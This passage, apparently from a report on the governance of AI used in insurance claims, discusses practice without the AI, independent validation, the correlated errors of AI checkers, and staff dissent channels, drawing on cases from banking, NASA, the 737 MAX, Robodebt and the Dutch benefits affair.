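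4. Before any letters go out, the office runs the AI on the same claims and has someone look at every disagreement, so that claimants don't bear the cost of the drill.
5. The team enters its decisions into the system, and the office checks that it has neither lost a claim nor paid one twice.
6. Someone with the authority to change the procedure corrects what went wrong, and the team repeats that part.

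An office may find its most serious problem with simple arithmetic before the drill begins. Suppose a reviewer takes 10 minutes to check an AI draft, but 30 minutes to decide a claim and write the letter without one. Without the AI, the team can handle only a third as many claims in the same hours. An office that issues 500 decisions a day would fall behind by about 333 on the first day of an outage, and by nearly 6,700 in a month.

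Better skills would hardly change this. The office would need more people, or a rule for deciding which claims can wait. If it cut staff after buying the AI, the shortfall would be even larger.

Skills can also matter in an outage, especially when people have relied on a system for many years. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated accounting system for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. An occasional drill might have shown this while they still had the system.

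One morning of working without the AI shows whether the office has a fallback, which an insurer needs if it ever wants to stop using the system by choice. It can't show how the office would manage for a month, when tired staff would be working through a growing backlog.

### What unaided work costs claimants

If the AI improves decisions, people whose cases staff decide without it get worse decisions. At the launch catch rate, 500 claims reviewed as usual result in 2 wrong decisions. If staff decided 500 claims a month without the AI and got 5% wrong, like the judges in the earlier example, they would make 25 wrong decisions, so 23 more claimants a month would be wrongly paid or refused.

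Unaided work could make up for its 23 additional wrong decisions if it made reviewers more careful the rest of the time. The other 9,500 claims contain 190 wrong drafts, and reviewers would have to raise their catch rate from 80% to about 92% to correct 23 more of them. With only 100 unaided claims a month, there would be about 5 additional wrong decisions, and a rise of just over 2 percentage points would make up for them. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests that some improvement is possible, but it does not show how large the improvement would be in an office.

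Two alternatives expose claimants to much less risk. Staff can work through a simulation, deciding closed claims for which the office has already established the right answer. They can also record their own decision on a live claim before seeing the AI's draft, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and then make the final decision.

| How staff handle 500 live claims | Wrong decisions that reach claimants |
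|---|---|
| Review the AI's drafts as usual | 2 |
| Decide without the AI | 25 |
| Decide first, then see the AI's draft | 5 |
| Review the AI's drafts as usual, and practise on 500 closed claims | 2 |

The figure of 5 for deciding first depends on how readily people change their minds. It assumes that the reviewer and the AI never make the same mistake, that reviewers keep all their correct answers, and that they switch to the AI's answer in 20 of the 25 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. To do as well as ordinary review, they would have to switch in 23 of the 25. This may be hard for someone who has just written down the opposite answer. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight even when they hadn't recorded their own answer first. Sending the disputed files to a second reviewer would reduce the risk of reviewers keeping a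 wrong answer.

Each of the three kinds of practice adds about 20 minutes a claim to ordinary review. Practising on 500 claims a month therefore takes each of 20 reviewers roughly eight hours, as much as a blind re-review of the same size. Simulation is the safest way to maintain skill, but a reviewer can't telephone the claimant in a closed case, and may take less care because nobody's money depends on the answer. If reviewers instead record a decision on a real claim before seeing the AI's, money still depends on their answer, and they immediately see where the AI disagrees.

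In some work, people can't make their own decision before seeing the AI's. An AI system for colonoscopy marks possible growths while the doctor is looking for them, so the doctor would have to examine the bowel twice, first without the AI and then with it.

All these costs depend on how much the AI helps, which the organization may not know. Mori and colleagues report that AI improved polyp detection in randomized trials, but that a meta-analysis of non-randomized studies in everyday practice found no improvement in detecting colorectal tumours and their precursors. If an AI system brings no benefit in a particular clinic, patients there lose nothing when doctors work without it. An organization should measure the benefit before it rules out unaided sessions as too dangerous or assumes they are harmless.

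### How often to practise

None of these studies compared practice schedules, so they don't show how many hours of practice a person needs. They do suggest how long a gap is too long. The decline in Poland appeared within three months, and the pilots in the 1971 study had lost cognitive skills after four. US aviation rules reflect the same difference between kinds of skill. According to Werfelman, pilots who haven't flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers, but after six months of inactivity they may no longer fly by instruments, which demands more thought.

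For work that depends on judgement, monthly practice is therefore a reasonable starting point, though the choice of a month is an inference from these studies. The office can adjust the schedule to its own results. If the team decides 500 closed claims a month and gets 5% wrong, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a large decline within a month and a smaller one over several months. If the error rate stays at its baseline for a year, the office could try practising less often. This would give it some of the evidence the FAA wants before an airline sets a quota.

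An office that never measured its unaided error rate can still estimate it by having qualified judges score a sample of the claims its staff decided before it adopted the AI. The comparison is imperfect, because the staff and the mix of claims may have changed, but it is better than assuming that staff made no errors before then.

To maintain attention, the evidence supports about ten minutes of manual work after 40 minutes of monitoring. The benefit lasted at least for the rest of the experiment, but it is not known whether handling one claim by hand at midday would keep a reviewer alert until evening. The timing of continuity drills depends less on the calendar than on changes in the organization. If the insurer cuts staff, changes supplier or gives the AI a new task, it should run another drill, because the result of the last one may no longer apply.

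## Independent challenge

Independent challenge means review of an AI system and its use by people who do not answer to those who gain from keeping it running. Someone has to decide what to do about the results of blind samples, planted errors and mornings without the AI. In the claims office, that would normally be the manager who bought the system and whose budget depends on it.

An organization has independent challenge when the people who challenge its AI system meet three conditions. They need a separate reporting line, so that nobody who gains from the system sets their pay or workload. They need to be competent to judge the system, which at an insurer means knowing both how the model behaves and how to decide a claim. They also need the power to stop or limit the system's use, or at least to refer the decision to someone senior to both them and the people they are challenging.

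Several familiar practices resemble independent challenge but usually fail one of these tests.

| Practice | What it can establish | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Whether the organization follows its own review procedures | Competence to judge the model itself |
| Red teaming, in which people attack a system to expose its failures | How the system can go wrong | Power to stop its use |
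| A colleague's second look | Whether one decision is right | A separate reporting line |

An insurer may need all of them, but if it has auditors and no challengers, the auditors can only report that there is no challenge to assess.

### What a bank's validator does

Banks have the most developed version of this practice. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the models banks use to price loans and estimate losses. Supervisors know it as SR 11-7. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) contains nearly the same text, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted in 2017. The guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The regulators held that this depends on incentives, competence and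 influence, which correspond closely to the three tests.

The person who does most of this work is a validator, who has neither built the model nor uses it, and has no stake in whether it passes. Validation has three parts:

1. **Conceptual soundness.** The validator examines the model's design, assumptions and data, then changes the inputs slightly to see whether the outputs change more than they should. At the claims office, a validator could reorder the documents in a file and check whether the AI still recommends the same decision.
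2. **Ongoing monitoring.** The validator checks that data still enter the model correctly, compares its results with those of another model, and studies the cases in which staff overrode it. If overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.
3. **Outcomes analysis.** The validator compares the model's predictions with what happened, using a period that the developers did not use to build it. Claims decisions have no such automatic outcome, so an insurer would have to use blind re-review and appeals.

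Under the 2011 guidance, validation began before a bank first used a model. If the validator found serious deficiencies, the bank was to withhold the model or tightly restrict its use until they were fixed, and to reject the model if they couldn't be fixed. The bank was then to review each model at least once a year and validate any material change.

The regulators also explained why organizations cannot rely on a model's users to challenge it. Users seldom object to an error that works in their favour, and may conclude that a model is safe because its results have been good for the business. For example, a claims manager who watches only the budget will tend to question an AI's wrongful payments, which show up as a cost, but not its wrongful refusals, which save the insurer money.

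The FDIC text suggests judging validators' influence by the times a bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of their work. An insurer can easily count these changes. A count of zero over three years would be a good reason to test the process by giving the validators a model with a known flaw, although it might mean that the models were excellent.

The regulators' guidance, based on supervisory and industry experience, describes good practice in detail but does not show how many bad decisions validators prevent.

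### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

SR 11-7 is no longer in force. The three agencies issued new guidance on April 17, 2026, and the Federal Reserve lists the 2011 letter as superseded. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds that agency's copy.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge, which it says needs expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change, but is looser in other respects. It drops the annual review and lets the timing vary with the model. Regulators now judge validation by the rigour of the review rather than by the reviewers' position in the organization. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before it has been validated, if the bank gives closer attention to the model's limits. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets,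 and they will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it.

The guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies consider both too new and fast-changing, and leave each bank to set suitable controls through its ordinary risk management. As a result, banks went several months without detailed federal guidance on challenging a language model that wrote to customers, although they had such guidance for traditional credit scores.

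The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4, 2026, with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, including ordinary systems. The framework lists "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" as one of 16 components and suggests more independent validation where a failure would do more harm.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says that validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary and a supplier can change it. Another law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), adds that consequential or rapidly changing uses may need more frequent challenge. However, the OCC's framework creates no new requirements and banks need not assess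 themselves against it, so independent challenge of their generative AI remains voluntary.

### The London Whale

In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office held a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies are likely to repay their debts. The office had exceeded its limit on value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day under normal conditions, and wanted to use a new model for this estimate. The bank's model review group, which sat outside the office, approved the model, and the office's reported risk fell by about half. The position, whose trader journalists nicknamed the London Whale, went on to lose roughly $6.2 billion that year.

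The bank's internal task force reported on the losses in January 2013. It found that the new model ran on spreadsheets and that people copied data into them by hand. The reviewers had noticed this and considered it prone to error, but they approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process. The office never finished doing so. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result. The task force also found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the office was pressing for approval.

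The faulty model made the position look about half as risky just when a breached limit should have forced the office to shrink it, though the model did not cause the trades to lose money. A good challenger would have asked why the measured risk had fallen so much when the traders had not sold close to half of the position.

On paper, the review group passed at least the first test and had the power to refuse approval. It gave up that power when it let the office use the model before the condition was met. At the claims office, a validator who finds that the AI misreads flood policies should keep it off flood claims until the developer has fixed the problem and someone has checked the fix. If the validator accepts a promise to fix it later, the manager has little reason to hurry.

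### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle programme ran its own schedule and could waive its own technical requirements. It also paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

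NASA set up such an independent authority under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to senior specialists called technical warrant holders. The task group that monitored NASA's return to flight accepted the plan for the authority, but did so before the authority had much of a record. In 2006 NASA moved to a broader arrangement, with separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and health that ran through its field centres.

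A better test of independent challenge came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break away from parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

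The safe landing shows little about who was right. Before the loss of Columbia, safety staff had been largely passive in the meetings about the foam strike. This time the challengers objected formally, and the decision went to the head of the agency, who had to give reasons for overruling them. NASA's new arrangement therefore met a weaker version of the third test, in which the challenger cannot stop the launch but can make sure that a named person at the top accepts the risk.

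### The Boeing 737 MAX

External oversight can also lose its independence, as it did when the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing first intended it for rare situations, then expanded its authority and had it rely on a single sensor. Each change was judged acceptable. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor data triggered the software on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

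The FAA had good reason to delegate work to Boeing's engineers, who knew the aircraft far better than the regulator could. But they worked for the company that wanted the certificate. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of the employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. Barkett and colleagues note that the FAA's own engineers raised concerns, but their managers overruled them.

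Deployers of AI face the same trade-off between knowledge and independence. The people who know a model best usually work for its developer, and those who know how the office uses it usually work for the manager. An outside consultant also depends on the manager if the manager decides whether to renew the contract. The insurer's board or chief risk officer could hire the consultant instead, and the vendor could supply information but not write the conclusions.

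Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff at AI companies report outside the chain of command responsible for shipping a product, and that they have the authority to halt it without being overruled by anyone in that chain. The inquiries into the shuttle and the 737 MAX make a good case that reviewers are less effective when they depend on the people they review, but accident inquiries can't show how often dependent reviewers do their job well.

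### Appointing someone to disagree

A cheaper proposal is to appoint a devil's advocate, a team member whose job is to argue against the plan. Unlike most ideas about independent challenge, this one has been tested in randomized experiments. Charles Schwenk combined many of them in a 1990 meta-analysis. Typically, some participants received an expert's recommendation, while others received the same recommendation with a critique. On average, those who saw the critique made better decisions.

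Criticism seems to be less useful when people know the critic is playing a part. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had an assigned devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to produce more original and better ideas, while role-played dissent tended to make them think of further arguments for the view they already held.

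These findings are compatible, because Schwenk usually compared role-played dissent with no critique, while Nemeth compared it with a real opponent. Role-played dissent may well be better than none and still do less than sincere disagreement. Both bodies of research used short laboratory tasks, so neither shows what happens when the same person has argued against the AI at every monthly meeting for two years. Colleagues would probably learn to discount that person's objections.

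If a claims office has to appoint a critic, it should ask for evidence as well as arguments. "Find ten refusals from last month that you think are wrong" is a better assignment than "argue against the system", because the manager can't dismiss ten faulty refusal letters as role-playing. The office would do even better to choose someone who already doubts the system, provided that person knows enough to examine those doubts.

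### Using a second AI as the challenger

A second AI system could check all 10,000 drafts a month without fatigue and with no financial stake in the result. The OCC's framework lists such testing, alongside human challenge, as a possible source of assurance. But a second system can't pass the third test of independent challenge, because software has only the power that a manager gives it. It may also lack the independence that matters most for catching errors, since two language models often make the same mistakes.

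Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), measured how strongly errors correlate across several hundred models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models that picked their wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so when one model checks another, upgrading both could make the check less independent.

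Buying the second AI from another company may not help either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a link between them.

Newer evidence from legal questions, which are closer to insurance claims, shows the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 95% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

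These were multiple-choice tests. A model that checks a draft does something different, and might notice an error that it would have made itself when writing. The results are a reason to measure a second AI's value before relying on it, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out a way to do so. He writes about software security, but the formula applies to any producer and checker:

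escape rate = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance.

The escape rate is the share of all drafts that are wrong and get past the checker. The covariance between the producer's error rate and the checker's miss rate is positive when the checker does worst on the same cases as the producer. If the covariance is zero, the escape rate is the product of the two average rates.

Suppose the claims office uses a second AI to check the first, and both have trouble with flood policies.

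| Type of claim | Drafts | Wrong drafts | Share of errors the checker misses | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Flood | 1,000 | 120 | 60% | 72 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 40% | 80 |

If the office tests the checker with planted errors spread evenly over all the files, nine in ten will be in ordinary claims. The checker will miss 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%, or 15%, of the planted errors. The manager would then expect 15% of the 200 real errors, or 30, to escape, but 80 do. In the formula, 0.02 × 0.15 gives 0.003 and the covariance adds 0.005, for a total of 0.008, or 80 drafts in 10,000.

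Ghanem calls the ratio of actual to expected escapes the coincident-failure ratio. Here it is 80 / 30, or about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean the two systems failed independently. An office can estimate the ratio by comparing how often the checker misses the first AI's own errors with how often it misses errors planted independently of that AI. Ghanem's wider claim is that AI systems built from the same material will fail together when they write, defend and attack software. He presents this as a hypothesis that still needs direct measurement.

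The second AI in this example is still worth having. If it also flags 1% of the sound drafts, people would reopen 218 files to find 120 real errors, which would take about 73 hours at 20 minutes per file. Deciding all 10,000 claims again from scratch would take more than 3,300 hours. But the manager might believe that the second AI catches 85% of errors and so cut the human review of flood claims, where it misses most of them.

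A different kind of check can catch some of what both models miss. Ordinary software, for example, can compare every payment with the policy limit without repeating a language model's misreading of a sentence. People add less independence than they might seem to. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The human challenger should form an opinion before seeing the second AI's, as in a blind re-review.

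### A small firm that depends on its vendor

Unlike a large insurer that can afford a validator, a firm with a dozen employees may have no one who understands the model, and its vendor may refuse to show how it works. Even the 2011 guidance did not necessarily require a simpler bank that relied on vendors to have its own modelling experts, but the bank still had to choose a model suited to its business and make sure it was appropriate for the intended use. The 2026 guidance likewise allows for vendors keeping their code and data secret. A bank can have an outside party validate the product, and can compare the product's outputs with real outcomes without seeing how it works inside.

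Small samples limit what such a firm can learn by itself. Suppose it hires a retired claims specialist for two days every quarter. At 20 minutes a file, the specialist can decide 48 claims in that time. If 2% of the AI's drafts are wrong, the sample will contain about one error on average and has a 38% chance of containing none, so the firm would learn almost nothing about the error rate from it.

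If 40 firms use the same product, their trade association could pool 48 files from each. The 1,920 files would contain about 38 errors, enough to show which kinds of claim the AI gets wrong, and one specialist report could serve every firm. The association would also have more power over the vendor than any member has alone. But the pooled test would cover only the shared product, so each firm would still have to check whether its own staff were reading the drafts.

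The contract can supply some of the missing information. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests that banks seek terms on material changes to the AI, incident reports, audit rights and liability for errors. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) recommends a testable definition of what the system may do, including when it must stop and ask a person. These are lawyers' suggestions for banks, and a vendor may offer a small firm only its standard terms.

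A firm that can't get its vendor's AI tested still controls what it uses the product for. The OCC's examiners may rate a simple program that can initiate transactions as riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts, because the harm depends on what the system can do. The firm could let the AI summarize files and draft letters, but have its own staff decide on refusals and large payments from the original documents. It would give up some of the savings but need less assurance about a model it can't examine.

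## Channels for dissent

People who handle claims all day may notice a fault before independent challengers, who see only the cases they choose to sample. A dissent channel lets staff object to a decision without risking punishment and requires the organization to give them a reasoned reply. For example, a reviewer at the claims office who thinks the AI misreads flood policies could use the channel to dispute her manager's decision to keep using the AI on them.

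A dissent channel is for a reviewer who thinks a lawful decision is a bad one, even if they have no personal grievance. By contrast, whistleblowers take evidence of wrongdoing to a regulator or the press, complaints lines deal with how an employer treats its staff, and error reports describe something that went wrong without disputing a decision.

Whistleblower laws may not protect an employee who uses a dissent channel. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach (2020) compared these channels at six US agencies in *Stifling Dissent*, written for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The federal office that investigates reprisals told the group that nobody had tested whether the law covers the use of such channels. *Stifling Dissent* also distinguishes channels that only make leaders aware of an objection from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion.

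### Retaining people who can object

A deployer has to keep its dissent channel when it automates, but the channel is of little use without people who see enough of the work to object. Suppose an office has 20 reviewers, each with a 5% chance of objecting to a recurring fault in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the office cuts the team to five, the chance falls to about 23%.

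Automation can also put the system between the objector and the person who should answer. If reviewers must enter objections as comments on the AI's drafts, and the AI summarizes those comments for the manager, the fault that makes it misread flood policies could distort the objections too. Staff may also hesitate to write candidly if they think software is reading their messages. In *Trust is Gone* (2026), the American Foreign Service Association's survey of US diplomats, some respondents worried that their employer would use AI to capture their emails. A deployer can avoid both problems by having staff send objections directly to a person, outside the system in dispute.

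### Diplomats, nuclear regulators and engineers

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Any employee who is a US citizen may write a message about foreign policy, and The Foreign Service Journal (2011) notes that supervisors can't stop or alter it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), the Policy Planning Staff passes the message to the Secretary of State and other senior officials. The staff must acknowledge it within two working days and send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days, but the author has no right of appeal.

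The citizenship rule leaves out many people. In the Congressional Research Service's count, two-thirds of the workforce were locally employed at overseas posts, and most such staff are foreign nationals. A deployer would create a similar gap if it had contractors review the AI's output but opened its dissent channel only to permanent employees.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear plants, has two procedures for dissent. One of them, the Non-Concurrence Process, lets an employee who helped write or review a document object before it becomes final, so that the objection can inform the decision. In one paper on changes to reactor inspections, for instance, NRC staff told the commissioners that they had considered a non-concurrence about how inspectors screen out minor findings.

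The Differing Professional Opinion process deals with decisions the agency has already made. Employees and contractors can both use it. As Van Schooten and Schwellenbach described it in 2020, it worked as follows:

1. The objector tries to settle the matter informally, or explains why not, and then submits a written objection. Someone else can submit it to keep the objector's name confidential.
2. The programme manager sets up a panel of at least three people, from outside the chains of command involved where possible. One should come from a list the objector supplies.
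3. The panel and the parties agree on a summary of the issues, so that nobody can answer an easier question than the one the objector asked.
4. The panel reads documents, interviews staff and writes a report.
5. A senior manager decides and explains the decision in writing. An employee can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations.

NASA introduced its procedure for handling dissent after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Under the version in force in 2020, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position. The lowest manager with authority over the matter decides, and the objector can appeal level by level up to NASA's administrator. The disputed work usually stops in the meantime. A manager may continue it only by accepting responsibility for the risk that a later decision will go the other way.

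| Procedure | Who may object | Who answers | Time limit | Average use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department Dissent Channel | Employees who are US citizens | Policy Planning Staff | 30 to 60 working days | Almost 9 a year, 1972–2017 |
| NRC non-concurrence | Employees who worked on the document | Usually a senior executive | None fixed | Almost 15 a year, 2010–2018 |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Employees and contractors | An office director or regional administrator | 120 days recommended | About 3 a year, 2010–2018 |
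| NASA dissent | NASA's own employees | The lowest manager with authority | None fixed | No central count |

The time limits do not always reflect how long cases take. The NRC took 200 to 300 days on most differing professional opinions between 2005 and 2013. A NASA official who helped with two cases said they took four to seven months.

### What happened to the objections and the objectors

Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found few public cases across the six agencies in which an objection changed a policy or led leaders to seriously reconsider it. The Congressional Research Service likewise concluded that State Department dissent messages may rarely affect foreign policy. It names one exception, a leaked 1992 message on Bosnia that some credit with helping to bring about the Dayton peace accords three years later.

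Berndt and Holzer are more positive in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, reporting that messages have led officials to adapt policies, change timelines and consult more widely. Both worked for the department, and Holzer had overseen the channel. Recent messages remain classified, so outsiders can't check how much influence they had.

Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found that changes and clarifications were fairly common at the NRC, though they give no rate. In 2019, for example, the agency clarified its policies after an employee objected to its handling of a new kind of reactor fuel. It had first rejected his objection and changed its position only after he appealed, which he could not have done at the State Department.

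All of these agencies forbid retaliation, but the rule has not always protected dissenters. In 1994 the US ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the Dissent Channel to oppose a visa for the president of Sinn Féin. The State Department's inspector general confirmed the retaliation, and the Secretary of State reprimanded Smith but let her keep her job.

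At the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), every respondent to a 2016 survey of people who had submitted a differing professional opinion reported some negative consequence, such as exclusion from meetings. In a 2013 survey, 75% of respondents who had used the non-concurrence process said they had received a worse performance rating because of it. These surveys covered few people and measured their beliefs about what had happened, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But the belief that dissent is punished can by itself keep others quiet, as the NRC has acknowledged.

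### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The NRC revised its procedures on March 6, 2026, to reduce the time each objection takes. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency was responding to an executive order and to the ADVANCE Act, which directs it to keep an objection's effect on schedules in proportion to the objection's safety significance. Michael King, the executive director for operations, said that the agency had been slow and that many of the issues were not very significant for safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also recommended scaling responses to safety significance.

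A regulator can't spend 300 days on every disagreement. But someone now has to judge how significant an objection is before anyone has fully investigated it, and the disagreement may be about its significance. Before Challenger, NASA's managers could have classed an objection to the O-rings as minor, because they had come to regard O-ring damage as acceptable.

The sections of the State Department's manual on the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum, which clears replies to dissenters, have been marked as under review since April 2025 (State Department's *Office of the Secretary of State* (2025)). A May 2026 copy of another part of the manual still mentions the internal dissent channel, so the channel appears to still exist, at least formally.

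Fewer experienced people remain at the State Department to use its dissent channel. *As global crises multiply, scores of US diplomats say they have been forced out* (Hansler, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the department completed the dismissal of nearly 250 foreign service officers, after cuts that also affected more than 1,000 civil servants. The department says it removed redundant positions and lost no capability. In a survey by the American Foreign Service Association, a union that opposes the cuts, some of the 1,061 members who responded described unwelcome news going unreported. Automation did not cause the cuts, but a department can keep its dissent procedure and still lose many of the people who knew enough to object.

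### Robodebt

Two welfare scandals show what can happen to warnings inside an organization that automates. The first is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used simple automation, not machine learning, to recover welfare overpayments. A royal commission reported on it in July 2023.

Australians' entitlement to income support depended on what they earned each fortnight. The Department of Human Services took annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and claimed a debt if the result didn't match what people had reported. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13. Averaging would give A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person would seem to have hidden earnings while on benefits.

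Compliance officers used to look into such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. From 2016 the department largely automated the process and left people to disprove the debts themselves. As a result, officers no longer handled many of the cases that would have shown them the calculation was wrong. Even so, several people warned the government.

| Date | Warning | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
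| December 2014 | A lawyer at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not fit the law | The minister's briefing mentioned a need for legislation, but the proposal sent to Cabinet said none was needed |
| Early 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of Human Services about wrong debts | The department kept the scheme running |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level |
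| August 2018 | An outside law firm advised in a draft that the method was unlawful | Officials left the advice in draft |

The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denies. The government did not concede in court until November 2019 that it could not base a debt on averaging alone. A federal judge later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

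Taylor's letter reached the top of her department, but she had no right to have someone independent of the scheme examine her cases and answer her. An answer from the Department of Human Services alone might have changed little, because the savings the government expected depended on the method she was questioning.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

In the Netherlands, parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to justify it later. The tax authority's benefits department wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters, and often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small error, such as a missing document. An algorithm that learned from past cases helped select applications for checking, but people read the law harshly and decided to pursue families.

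In 2014 the department stopped payments to about 300 parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser in the department, reviewed their treatment and concluded in a memo that the department had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents.

Her memo went to managers in the benefits department, who did not follow its advice. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints against the government, also recommended compensation. The parents began to receive it only in late 2019, and parliament saw the memo in October 2020. Two months later a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned in January 2021.

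Palmen had the knowledge, the position and a written argument, but her warning reached only the managers whose department she was criticizing. If the rules had required those managers to send her memo and their reply to someone outside the department, they would at least have had to explain why the parents should wait.

### From seeing a problem to telling a leader

A dissent channel is meant to let people who see a problem report it so that leaders learn of it, but people may not see the problem, those who do may not report it, and their reports may not reach leaders.

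Staff often see problems, as Taylor and Palmen did, but they may see only part of a problem. A reviewer who handles 500 drafts a month may see one or two bad flood decisions and take them for isolated mistakes. Reviewers can recognize a pattern more easily if the office shares the results of its blind samples with them.

The second step is weaker, because people who see a problem often keep quiet. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. James Detert and Amy Edmondson reported in 2011 that people hold unspoken rules about when speaking up is unsafe. For example, people believe that they should never go over the boss's head, that they need solid data or a solution first, and that speaking up will harm their career.

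People who use a dissent channel have to break the first of these rules. A diplomat wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2015) that she asked earlier dissenters for advice before sending a message. One told her that he probably wouldn't send it if he were in her place.

Knowing that others have seen the same fault can also discourage people from reporting it. In 2019, Insiya Hussain and colleagues found in a field study and experiments that employees were less likely to raise an issue when they thought their colleagues also knew about it. The 20 reviewers in the earlier calculation may therefore not act independently. A larger team would have more potential objectors, but each might leave it to someone else to object.

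Managers' behaviour seems to matter more than whether a form exists. Detert and Ethan Burris found that employees of a restaurant chain spoke up more when they thought their managers were open to it. This finding is a correlation and concerns ordinary conversations with a boss, but it fits the NRC's experience. The agency has detailed procedures, yet 20% of respondents to its 2015 staff survey did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

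Leaders may think less of a person who raises an objection. Burris found in 2012 that managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who spoke in support of it, and were less likely to back their ideas. This is a reason to have someone other than the objector's own manager decide how to respond to the objection.

None of this research compared organizations with a formal channel to similar ones without one, so it can't show how many more warnings a channel would reveal.

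### Filing dissent away

A formal channel may also help leaders ignore dissent. They can thank the objector, send a polite reply that restates the policy, and point to the channel as proof that they listen. William Macomber, a senior official when the State Department created its channel, said he wanted to keep dissent "in the house". Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found that replies often did not address the objector's argument.

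A drop in the use of a dissent channel may mean that people are raising their views in other ways or that they have given up, and the count alone can't distinguish the two. When diplomats sent fewer messages through their channel in the 1980s, the head of the Foreign Service suggested that this might show the system was working, because people were raising their views in other ways (Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*).

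Defenders can reply that requiring managers to answer in writing creates a record. A manager who rejects an objection has to give reasons and will find it harder to claim later that nobody warned him. The record helps most if outsiders can obtain it. In 1974 Thomas Boyatt, who ran the State Department's Cyprus desk, used the channel to criticize US policy there. He soon lost his post, and waited four months for a reply that was due within 60 days. The department released his memo more than 30 years later, after losing a lawsuit.

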